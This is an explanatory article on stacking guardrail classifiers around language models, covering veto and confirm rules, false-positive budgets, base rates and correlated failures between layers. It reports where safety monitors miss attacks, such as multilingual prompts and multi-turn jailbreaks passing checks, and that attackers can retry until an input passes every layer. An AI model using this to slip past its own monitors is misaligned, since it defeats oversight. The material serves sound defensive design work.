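# Stacked guardrail classifiers: error rates, correlated failures and evasion

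## What a stack of guardrail classifiers is

A guardrail classifier is a model or a rule that labels a request to a language model, the model's answer, or the two together as allowed or not allowed. Companies that run AI services use them to keep a chatbot from, for example, explaining how to make a nerve agent, and they often use more than one. Two or more guardrail classifiers around the same language model form a stack, and each one is a layer.

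*guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls that run alongside AI agents, describes several toolkits for building a stack. In NeMo Guardrails, a developer writes a sequence of checks to run before and after each call to the model. LlamaFirewall combines a scanner for insecure code, a check on whether an agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a detector of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules.

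### The path of a request

Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot. An input check examines the text first. If it flags the text, the service sends back a stock refusal and the language model never runs.

If the input check passes a question, the model may still refuse to answer, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. This trained refusal is not a guardrail classifier (it comes from the model's own weights and produces no separate label), but it stops some of what the input check lets through. How much it stops depends heavily on the attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own failed to block 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, reports that nine kinds of attack on an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from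 Meta, succeeded 23.7% of the time on average.

When the model complies, an output check examines its answer, either while the model is generating it or once it is complete. If the check flags the answer, the system replaces it with a refusal. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a production design for AI agents, uses the same arrangement, with one check before the agent and one after. Both compare the text with a written description of the agent's purpose, so a harmless request can fail because it is off topic.

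### Kinds of layer

The simplest layer checks text for matches against a list of forbidden words or patterns, which takes very little computation. One detector in the survey by Wang and colleagues uses patterns to find phone numbers and email addresses. Pattern rules are easy to explain and audit, but they catch only what their writers anticipated, so a forbidden request can pass if it is phrased in a new way.

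A fine-tuned guard model is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples of allowed and forbidden text. It takes in the request, the answer or both, and returns a label or a score. Llama Guard also returns the category of harm. WildGuard classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The delay and memory use a guard model adds depend largely on its size. Prompt Guard, with 86 million parameters, added almost no delay or memory use in the benchmark, whereas GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest guardrails and used the most memory.

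Instead of training a classifier, an operator can instruct a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Software appends the request or answer to a fixed prompt and extracts a verdict from the reply. The operator can then change the policy by rewriting the prompt. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. *Persona Guardrail* uses a mid-sized language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for its input check, chosen over a fine-tuned classifier and a method that compares each request with stored examples.

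A probe is a small classifier whose input is the guarded model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. In the simplest version, which Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the results, and averages over all tokens to get one score. A short harmful passage in a long document barely changes that average, so one of their improved designs relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as language-model judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes require access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot add one.

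An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request that produced it. The term refers only to the classifier's input, so a guard model, a judge or a probe can be an exchange classifier. The added context can prevent many false positives. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% when it saw only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also saw the answer. However, an exchange classifier can't finish before there is an answer to judge. With the same underlying guard model, the version that waited for the answer was always slower than the version that checked only the prompt.

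### Misses, false positives and attack success

A layer's miss rate, also called its false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most guard models and probes produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the layer flags the input. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, so the best setting depends on how the operator weighs the two errors. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

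Two further rates describe the whole service. The refusal rate is the share of a given body of traffic that ends in a refusal, whatever the cause. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer. An attack succeeds only if the checks miss it and the model complies, so this rate is different from the miss rate, though people sometimes confuse the two. The invented figures below show the difference for a service with one input check and no output check. Of 1,000 requests, 100 are harmful, all of them attack attempts.

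| What happens | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check blocks | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Input check passes, model refuses | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Input check passes, model answers | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The check missed 30 of 100 harmful requests, a miss rate of 30%. The model refused 18 of those 30, so the attack success rate is 12%. The check's false positive rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%, and the refusal rate for all traffic is 115 out of 1,000, or 11.5%. If the operator switched to a model that never refused, the attack success rate would rise to 30%, but the miss rate would stay at 30%.

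Miss rates and attack success rates differ even more in real measurements. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of attacks on average, yet only 16.3% succeeded. It passed all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and the model gave a harmful answer to 4.4% of them. It also passed every attempt by X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, and 91% of those succeeded. Attack success also depends on the model behind the guardrail. Llama Guard passed 56.3% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and attack success on those prompts was 6.2% with Llama-3-8B but 19.4% with Vicuna-13B, an older model.

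Miss rates for input checks and output checks are not directly comparable either. Wang and colleagues count a miss by an output check only when harmful content gets out, so an attack that the model refuses doesn't count as a miss. By this measure, Llama Guard missed 70.4% of attacks as an input check and 22.5% as an output check, but the attack success rate was nearly the same in both positions, at 22.7% and 22.5%. With no guardrail, it was 23.7%.

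Similarly, a low refusal rate is informative about false positives only when the traffic is mostly harmless. This is roughly why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrates the systems it compares so that each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

### How layers combine

A service with several layers needs a rule for combining their labels into one decision. Under a veto rule, the stack blocks a request if any layer flags it. A harmful request then has to get past every layer, but a false positive from any one layer is enough to block a harmless request. Under a confirm rule, the stack blocks a request only if an earlier layer flags it and a later one confirms the flag. The later layer can correct the earlier layer's false positives, but it can also let through harmful requests that the earlier layer correctly flagged.

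A stack can stop before all its layers have run, which is called an early exit. A stack that stops on block exits as soon as one layer blocks the request. Under a veto rule this doesn't change any decisions, because one flag is enough to block. A stack that stops on clear exits as soon as one layer judges the input harmless. If that layer is wrong, the later layers don't run and can't correct the error.

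An escalation cascade saves compute by stopping when the first stage clears a request. The first stage uses little compute and checks everything, then sends only what it flags to a second stage that uses more. Kramár and colleagues built a variant with two thresholds on a probe's score. A score at or below the lower threshold clears the request immediately, a score at or above the upper one blocks it immediately, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a language-model judge.

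### The argument for stacking

The case for stacking is that no known check catches everything, and for the gravest harms even rare misses may be too many. If one layer misses an attack, another may catch it, so no single layer has to be perfect. The layers also act at different stages between the request and the answer. A single input has to disguise the request well enough to pass the input check, get the model to comply, and produce an answer that passes the output check.

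Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a numerical example to show how combining safety techniques in general can reduce risk. If their failures are independent, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, applies this reasoning with few reservations. It draws each layer from a different field and multiplies the layers' failure rates to get the chance of a complete failure. The same arithmetic appears in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with the complaint that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth."

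The idea is much older than language models. Engineers call it defence in depth, a phrase first used for the interlocking trenches of the First World War. According to NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", and "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958. By 1996, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published the report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, the concept had five levels, running from careful design, through the control of faults and accidents, to emergency response outside the plant. Each level is there in case the one before it fails. The report calls the independence of the levels "a key element" and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could disable several of them together.

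The best-known picture of stacked safeguards comes from medicine and accident research. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Papers such as *CivicShield* cite this model to justify multiplying failure rates, but Reason does not multiply them in his article. He stresses that mishaps are far from random and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors, whoever is involved.

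The argument therefore depends on the layers making different errors. The errors need not be fully independent, but if every layer missed the same inputs, ten layers would protect no better than one. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a note from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes three separate checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient, all of which haste can defeat in an emergency. There is some evidence that guardrails' errors do differ. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe combined with a small fine-tuned language model did better than either alone, even though the language model was the weaker of the two.

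Guardrails also face deliberate attacks, which hospitals mostly do not. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how people understand the metaphor, points out that it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Someone attempting a jailbreak can try one input after another until one gets past every layer.

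## How the combining rule sets misses and false alarms

A stack's error rates are easiest to calculate when its layers err independently, meaning that one layer's mistake on a request gives no information about whether another layer will make the same mistake. Real layers often break this assumption, but it's a useful starting point, and some of the results below hold without it.

### Veto and confirm rules

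The layers of a stack have miss rates m₁, m₂, … and false positive rates f₁, f₂, … . Under a veto rule, a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, so if the layers err independently, the stack's miss rate is m₁ × m₂ × … . A harmless request gets through only if every layer clears it, which each layer does with probability 1 − f, so under the same assumption the stack's false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)… .

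A confirm rule blocks a request only if every layer flags it, which swaps the two formulas. The false positive rate becomes f₁ × f₂ × …, because every layer must wrongly flag a harmless request for the stack to block it. The miss rate becomes 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…, because a harmful request gets through if any layer misses it.

If two layers each have a 10% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate, the veto rule gives a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and a false positive rate of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The confirm rule gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and a false positive rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Compared with a single layer, the veto rule cuts misses tenfold and roughly doubles false positives, while the confirm rule cuts false positives a hundredfold and roughly doubles misses. The confirm rule's reduction is larger only because each layer's false positive rate is lower than its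 miss rate.

Multiplying the miss rates of real layers sometimes gives a good estimate of their combined miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. The product of these rates is 1.4%, and the two checks together missed 1.3% (7 of 560). Pairs of judges, however, missed far more than the product of their individual rates.

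### When harm is rare

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose that it is one in 10,000, and that a million requests arrive. Then 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless, and the example layers would produce these results:

| Stack | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
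| Two layers, veto | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two layers, confirm | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The veto stack has the lowest miss rate, but about 199 of every 200 requests it blocks are harmless. Even if it blocked all 100 harmful requests, only 0.5% of its blocks would be correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful requests.

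The number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped also rises. The first layer blocks about 111 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Adding the second under a veto rule stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 9,899 more harmless ones, or about 1,100 for each additional harmful request stopped.

The confirm stack does better because its second layer checks only the requests that the first layer flags. Of those 10,089 requests, 90 are harmful, a base rate of 0.9% instead of 0.01%. At that higher base rate, a 1% false positive rate produces far fewer false alarms for each harmful request caught.

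Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If b is the base rate, m the stack's miss rate and f its false positive rate, precision is b(1 − m) divided by b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, applies this formula to an ensemble whose false positive rate was 9.4 times that of one of its detectors. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of that detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

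When b is small, precision depends roughly on the ratio of b to f, so if harm is ten times rarer, the false positive rate must be ten times lower to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. In the second case, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

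Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits the base-rate argument in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. Even if the test found every case, about 99% of positive results would be wrong. People tend to focus on the 1% and overlook how rare the disease is.

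Prompt injection is text written to override a model's instructions. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) argue that a detector can separate injections from harmless prompts well on average and still block too many legitimate requests to be usable, because harmless prompts often dominate real traffic. They therefore compare detectors at low false positive rates as well as on overall accuracy.

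A stack with low precision can still be a reasonable choice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection*, which concerns malicious commands on company computers, recommends accepting extra false alarms because human analysts can sort through them. A chatbot that blocks automatically has no such analyst, but an operator worried about weapons of mass destruction might still accept a thousand wrong refusals to stop one additional dangerous answer. In the table, the veto stack lets through one harmful request, compared with 19 for the confirm stack. Operators can also raise the base rate by checking only the riskiest requests, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests for high-value decisions.

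### Limits that hold without independence

The combining rule alone sets some limits on error rates, however much the layers' errors overlap. A veto stack misses a request only if every layer misses it, so its miss rate can't exceed the lowest miss rate among its layers. Yang uses this bound to work out how bad overlapping errors can get. For false positives, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the range for any rule that raises an alarm when at least one detector does. The stack's false positive rate is at least the highest rate among its layers and at most the sum of their rates. It reaches the sum when no two layers flag the same harmless request.

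For a confirm stack, the limits are reversed. The stack misses everything its first stage misses, however accurate the second stage is, and the second stage can also overrule correct flags. The stack's miss rate is therefore at least the larger of the two stages' miss rates and at most their sum. Its false positive rate is at most the smaller of the two stages' false positive rates.

For two layers with 10% miss rates and 1% false positive rates, the limits are:

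| Rule | Misses if independent | Possible range | False positives if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1% | 0–10% | 1.99% | 1–2% |
| Confirm | 19% | 10–20% | 0.01% | 0–1% |

Each rule has a nearly certain drawback and a benefit that depends on how the layers' errors overlap. A veto stack's false positive rate will be between 1% and 2%, but its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to that of a single layer. For the confirm stack, the 45% precision in the earlier example depends on the layers wrongly flagging different harmless requests. If both always flagged the same ones, perhaps because the word "kill" triggers both, the false positive rate would stay at 1% and precision would fall below 1%.

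These limits assume that layers only label requests. A layer that rewrites the prompt can change how the model and the other layers respond. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured a stack that refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one of its members when each ran separately.

### Voting among three or more layers

With three layers, an operator can also block a request when any two of them flag it. If the layers are independent and have the same error rates as before, this majority vote misses a harmful request when at least two layers miss it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same calculation for false positives gives about 0.03%. Both rates are lower than a single layer's. A three-layer veto would miss 0.1% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2.97% of harmless ones, while a three-layer confirm rule would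 miss 27.1% and wrongly flag one harmless request in a million. In the million-request example, the majority vote would stop 97 harmful requests and block about 300 harmless ones, so about a quarter of its blocks would be correct. A majority vote has to run at least two layers on every request.

A majority vote of independent layers with equal error rates improves on a single layer whenever each is wrong less than half the time. If the layers aren't independent, the vote can do worse than any of them. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests, and every missed request is missed by exactly two layers. The three miss rates add up to 30%, which counts each missed request twice, so 15% of harmful requests get through. A veto stack can't miss more than its best layer does, because a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it.

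In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three language-model judges each passed or rejected the proofs in a 1,000-item benchmark. A veto rule accepts a proof only if all three judges pass it. Compared with a majority vote, this rule raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct by 11 percentage points, to 85.5%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted by 13.5 points, to 77.7%. When two judges were used under the same rule, a pair's strictness depended mostly on its stricter judge.

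### Sharing a false positive budget

The examples so far add layers without changing the existing layers' thresholds, which makes any extra veto layer look useful. Even a layer that flagged 10% of all requests at random would cut a 10% miss rate to 9%, but it would also wrongly block about 10% of harmless traffic.

A fair comparison instead holds the false positive rate of the whole stack constant, so that both options block the same number of harmless requests. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, do this when comparing activation-based detectors with a model's own refusals. They set each detector's threshold so that it flags the same number of harmless prompts as the model refuses, then count the harmful prompts each one catches.

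If the whole stack has a false positive budget, its layers must share it. Leong gives two ways to divide a budget α equally among k veto layers. Allowing each layer a rate of α/k is always safe, because the stack's false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates. If the layers' false positives are independent, each layer can have a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For two layers and a 1% budget, the first method gives 0.5% each and the second about 0.501%, so assuming independence gains almost nothing. Either way, both layers need stricter thresholds than they would have alone, so each misses more.

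Suppose that layer A is a good classifier and layer B a weaker one, with these invented miss rates:

| False positive rate allowed | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 60% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 40% |

Suppose a stack flags a request whenever classifier A or classifier B does, and their misses are independent. At a 1% false-alarm rate each, A misses 10% of harmful requests and B misses 50%, so the stack misses 5%, half of what A misses alone. But the stack wrongly flags nearly 2% of harmless requests, and A alone would miss only 4% at that rate. If the operator must keep false alarms at 1% overall and splits that budget evenly, A misses 20% and B misses 60%, so the stack misses 12%. A alone at 1% misses only 10%, so the stack does worse even with independent misses.

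With an even split, B has to catch more than half of what A misses at the stricter threshold. If B were as good as A and its misses were independent of A's, it would catch 80% of what A misses, and the stack would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The gain shrinks as the two layers miss more of the same requests.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran the comparison on real detectors, using four guard models and three probes. The test used 344 harmful requests that Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, the best single detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344. Adding WildGuard under a veto rule, with both thresholds unchanged, reduced the misses to 108.

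However, that pair flagged 1.8% of the ordinary prompts. At the same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the apparent gain came from flagging more prompts. Karne then tightened the thresholds of all 21 pairs until each flagged no more than 1% of ordinary prompts. No veto pair beat the best single detector. The best pair missed 163 (95% confidence interval 145 to 180), so it did about as well as gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven detectors together missed 184.

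The overlap between the two detectors' misses explains only a little of this. If their misses had been independent at the tighter thresholds, the pair would have missed 149, four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Tightening the thresholds had already removed most of the benefit. In a separate run that tested several thresholds, lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% raised its misses from 162 to 238.

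This detector may be unusually sensitive to such changes, because its scores bunch so closely near the maximum that some verdicts at the 1% threshold depend on numerical noise. Karne also tightened both members of a pair equally, whereas an operator can give the stronger one a larger share of the false-alarm budget. If the operator chooses the split well, a pair shouldn't do worse than its stronger member, because the operator could give that member the whole budget. Still, the result shows that a good catch rate at unchanged thresholds is weak evidence for adding a layer. Leong's figures have this limitation, as the paper acknowledges. One, two and three extra detectors caught 46, 48 and 48 of 49 attacks that had fooled the main classifier, with no adjustment for the false alarms that each one added.

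Dividing the false positive allowance equally can be wasteful when each layer suits a different attack. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined three signals from models that write by filling in blanked-out words over many steps. They split a 10% false positive allowance equally among the signals. On one model, one signal ranked prompts from an attack called DIJA well above most harmless prompts, but the stack caught only 10% of them, about the same share as it was allowed to flag among harmless prompts. The other two signals tended to score this attack as safer than ordinary prompts, so their two-thirds of the allowance added almost no detections.

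### Combining scores instead of votes

A yes-or-no vote discards how close each layer came to flagging a request. Suppose two layers each flag anything scoring above 0.9. A request scoring 0.85 on both layers would get through under either a veto rule or a confirm rule, but averaging the scores and blocking anything above 0.8 would stop it. Averaging works well when harmful requests get moderate scores from several layers and harmless requests seldom do. It works badly when only one layer can detect the harm. Scores of 0.95 and 0.2 average to 0.575, so the request gets through, although a veto would have stopped it.

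Karne tested pairs of detectors by ranking each detector's score against its scores on ordinary prompts, averaging the two ranks, and setting a threshold that flagged 1% of those prompts. With this method, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard missed 133 requests, compared with 163 under the veto rule and 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. This was the only one of the 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single detector. Pairing gpt-oss-safeguard with Llama Guard 3, by far the weakest of the seven detectors on these requests, led to 305 misses with averaging and 216 under the veto rule.

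A raw score of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another, or even from the same classifier on different traffic. Using ranks avoids this problem. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of two detectors for a rare heart condition, found that averaging raw scores worked slightly better than combining ranks on data like the training data. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.737 for raw scores and 0.717 for ranks. But the same detector's scores differed in scale by a factor of 2.7 between two data collections, so the study chose ranks for deployment to get a result that keeps its meaning at a new site.

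Bach and colleagues compared four ways of combining their three signals, all held to a false positive rate of at most 10%. The first was the veto with an equal split. The second put the signals on a common scale and set one threshold on the highest of the three. The third added them up, which is equivalent to averaging. The fourth used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to learn a weight for each signal from labelled examples. The share of attacks each method caught was:

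| Model and attack | Veto, equal split | Highest score | Sum of scores | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

Taking the highest score is still a veto, since one high signal is enough to block. Because the signals' false positives overlapped, the stack flagged only 8.7% to 9.3% of harmless prompts under the equal split. A single threshold on the highest score could use the rest of the allowed false positives, so it did as well as the equal split or slightly better. Summing did worse in two of the four cases, where adding the weaker signals diluted the strongest one.

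The learned weights caught two to three times as many attacks on the LLaDA models, where no single signal was strong enough, but did worse on Dream-7B, where one signal already accounted for most of the detection. They also require labelled attacks, so an operator with no labelled examples of a new kind of attack can't know whether the weights will suit it. Bach and colleagues recommend using the highest score by default, and learned weights only where labelled data exist.

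## How shared errors weaken a stack

When the layers of a veto stack tend to miss the same harmful inputs, multiplying their miss rates underestimates the share of harmful inputs that get past the stack. This overlap is called co-failure. For two layers, one extra number is enough to correct the estimate.

### The correlation between two layers

Suppose two layers judge the same harmful inputs, and someone records a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. The phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between the two layers' records. It is 0 if the misses are uncorrelated and 1 if the records are identical. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of inputs that both layers miss is exactly

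joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second comes from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two records is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and dividing it by both standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* uses this identity to work out when adding a layer is worthwhile.

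If both layers miss 10% and φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, instead of 1%. The more accurate the layers are, the further a given φ pushes the result from the product:

| φ | Joint misses, two 10% layers | Joint misses, two 1% layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two layers each fail 1% of the time, even a φ of 0.1 between their failures, a weak correlation by most standards, makes them fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

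Positive correlation between two layers' misses reduces the benefit of the second layer, but eliminates it only if the second layer misses everything the first one does. If both layers have a 10% miss rate and their misses correlate at φ = 0.4, the second catches 54% of what the first misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent. With a fixed false positive budget, however, the layers need stricter thresholds, and the additional misses these cause may outweigh the smaller benefit.

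### Why φ often can't reach 1

For φ to be 1, the two records must be identical, so the layers must have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 5% of harmful inputs and the other misses 20%, at least 15% of inputs get past only the weaker layer. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller miss rate, p₁, and putting that limit into the identity gives the largest possible φ:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

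The maximum φ for these two layers is 0.46, so a φ of 0.4 means that the overlap is nearly complete, even though the number looks moderate. 4.5% of inputs get past both layers, and the weaker layer catches only about a tenth of what the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports φ both as measured and as a share of its maximum. φ also has a lower limit, which is about −0.11 for two layers that each miss 10% of inputs. At that value, they never miss the same input.

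With three or more layers, knowing φ for every pair is not enough to determine how often all the layers miss the same input. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of inputs and every pair has a φ of 0.4. All three might miss the same 4.6% of inputs, or they might never all miss the same one. An average φ can mislead as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. When errors clustered in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the panel's majority votes became less reliable.

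### Hard inputs are enough to cause co-failure

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and don't influence each other. The standard demonstration comes from work on flight-control software, which engineers hoped to make more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled what happens when some inputs are harder than others. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls their model the first major breakthrough in the mathematics of diverse software.

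The model gives each input x a number θ(x), the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty. If an engineer picks two programs independently and at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². The overall joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs. Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance,

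joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, so only then do the programs fail independently. Low failure rates don't guarantee independence, because rare failures may all fall on the same few inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails together 26% of the time, not 25%, even though neither toss affects the other.

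The effect is larger when a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Suppose that 10% of harmful inputs are hard, and that every layer misses a hard input with probability 0.73 and any other input with probability 0.03. Each layer then misses 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 10%, of all harmful inputs. Two layers both miss 0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03², or 5.4%, which gives a φ of 0.49 even though neither layer influences the other. A third layer reduces joint misses to 3.9% and a fourth to 2.8%, whereas multiplying the individual miss rates would give 0.1% and 0.01%. Almost all the inputs that get past the first two layers are hard, and each additional layer catches only 27% of hard inputs.

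Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for majority votes. They had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so they assumed that no program would fail on about 99% of inputs and that a few programs would fail on the rest. Under these assumptions, five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures had been independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures had been independent.

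The model assumes that all layers are drawn at random from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. That may be roughly true of several language-model judges, but it's less plausible for a judge and a list of forbidden patterns. Suppose instead that a different 10% of inputs is hard for each of two layers, with the same miss probabilities as before. Both layers would then miss only 0.5% of inputs, half the rate expected if their errors were independent. Hard inputs therefore weaken a stack only to the extent that the same inputs are hard for its different layers.

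### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

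Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the other 21 were each correct on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

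Some faults also appeared in programs from both universities. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too. Counting only those failures, φ is about 0.4, the maximum for failure rates this unequal.

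Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Testing may also remove one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, which would make the surviving faults more likely to be shared.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single application and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They conclude that redundant programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but say the experiment did not show that redundancy is useless. The experiment is only an analogy for guardrails, because it used random test cases, while an attacker searches for weaknesses.

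### Other causes of shared errors

Layers may also fail together because of how developers built them or what information they receive. The remedy depends on the cause, even when the joint miss rate is the same. If an input is hard for every available classifier, the operator needs a better one. But if the layers miss inputs because of a fault in a shared training dataset, a layer of ordinary quality trained on other data may catch them.

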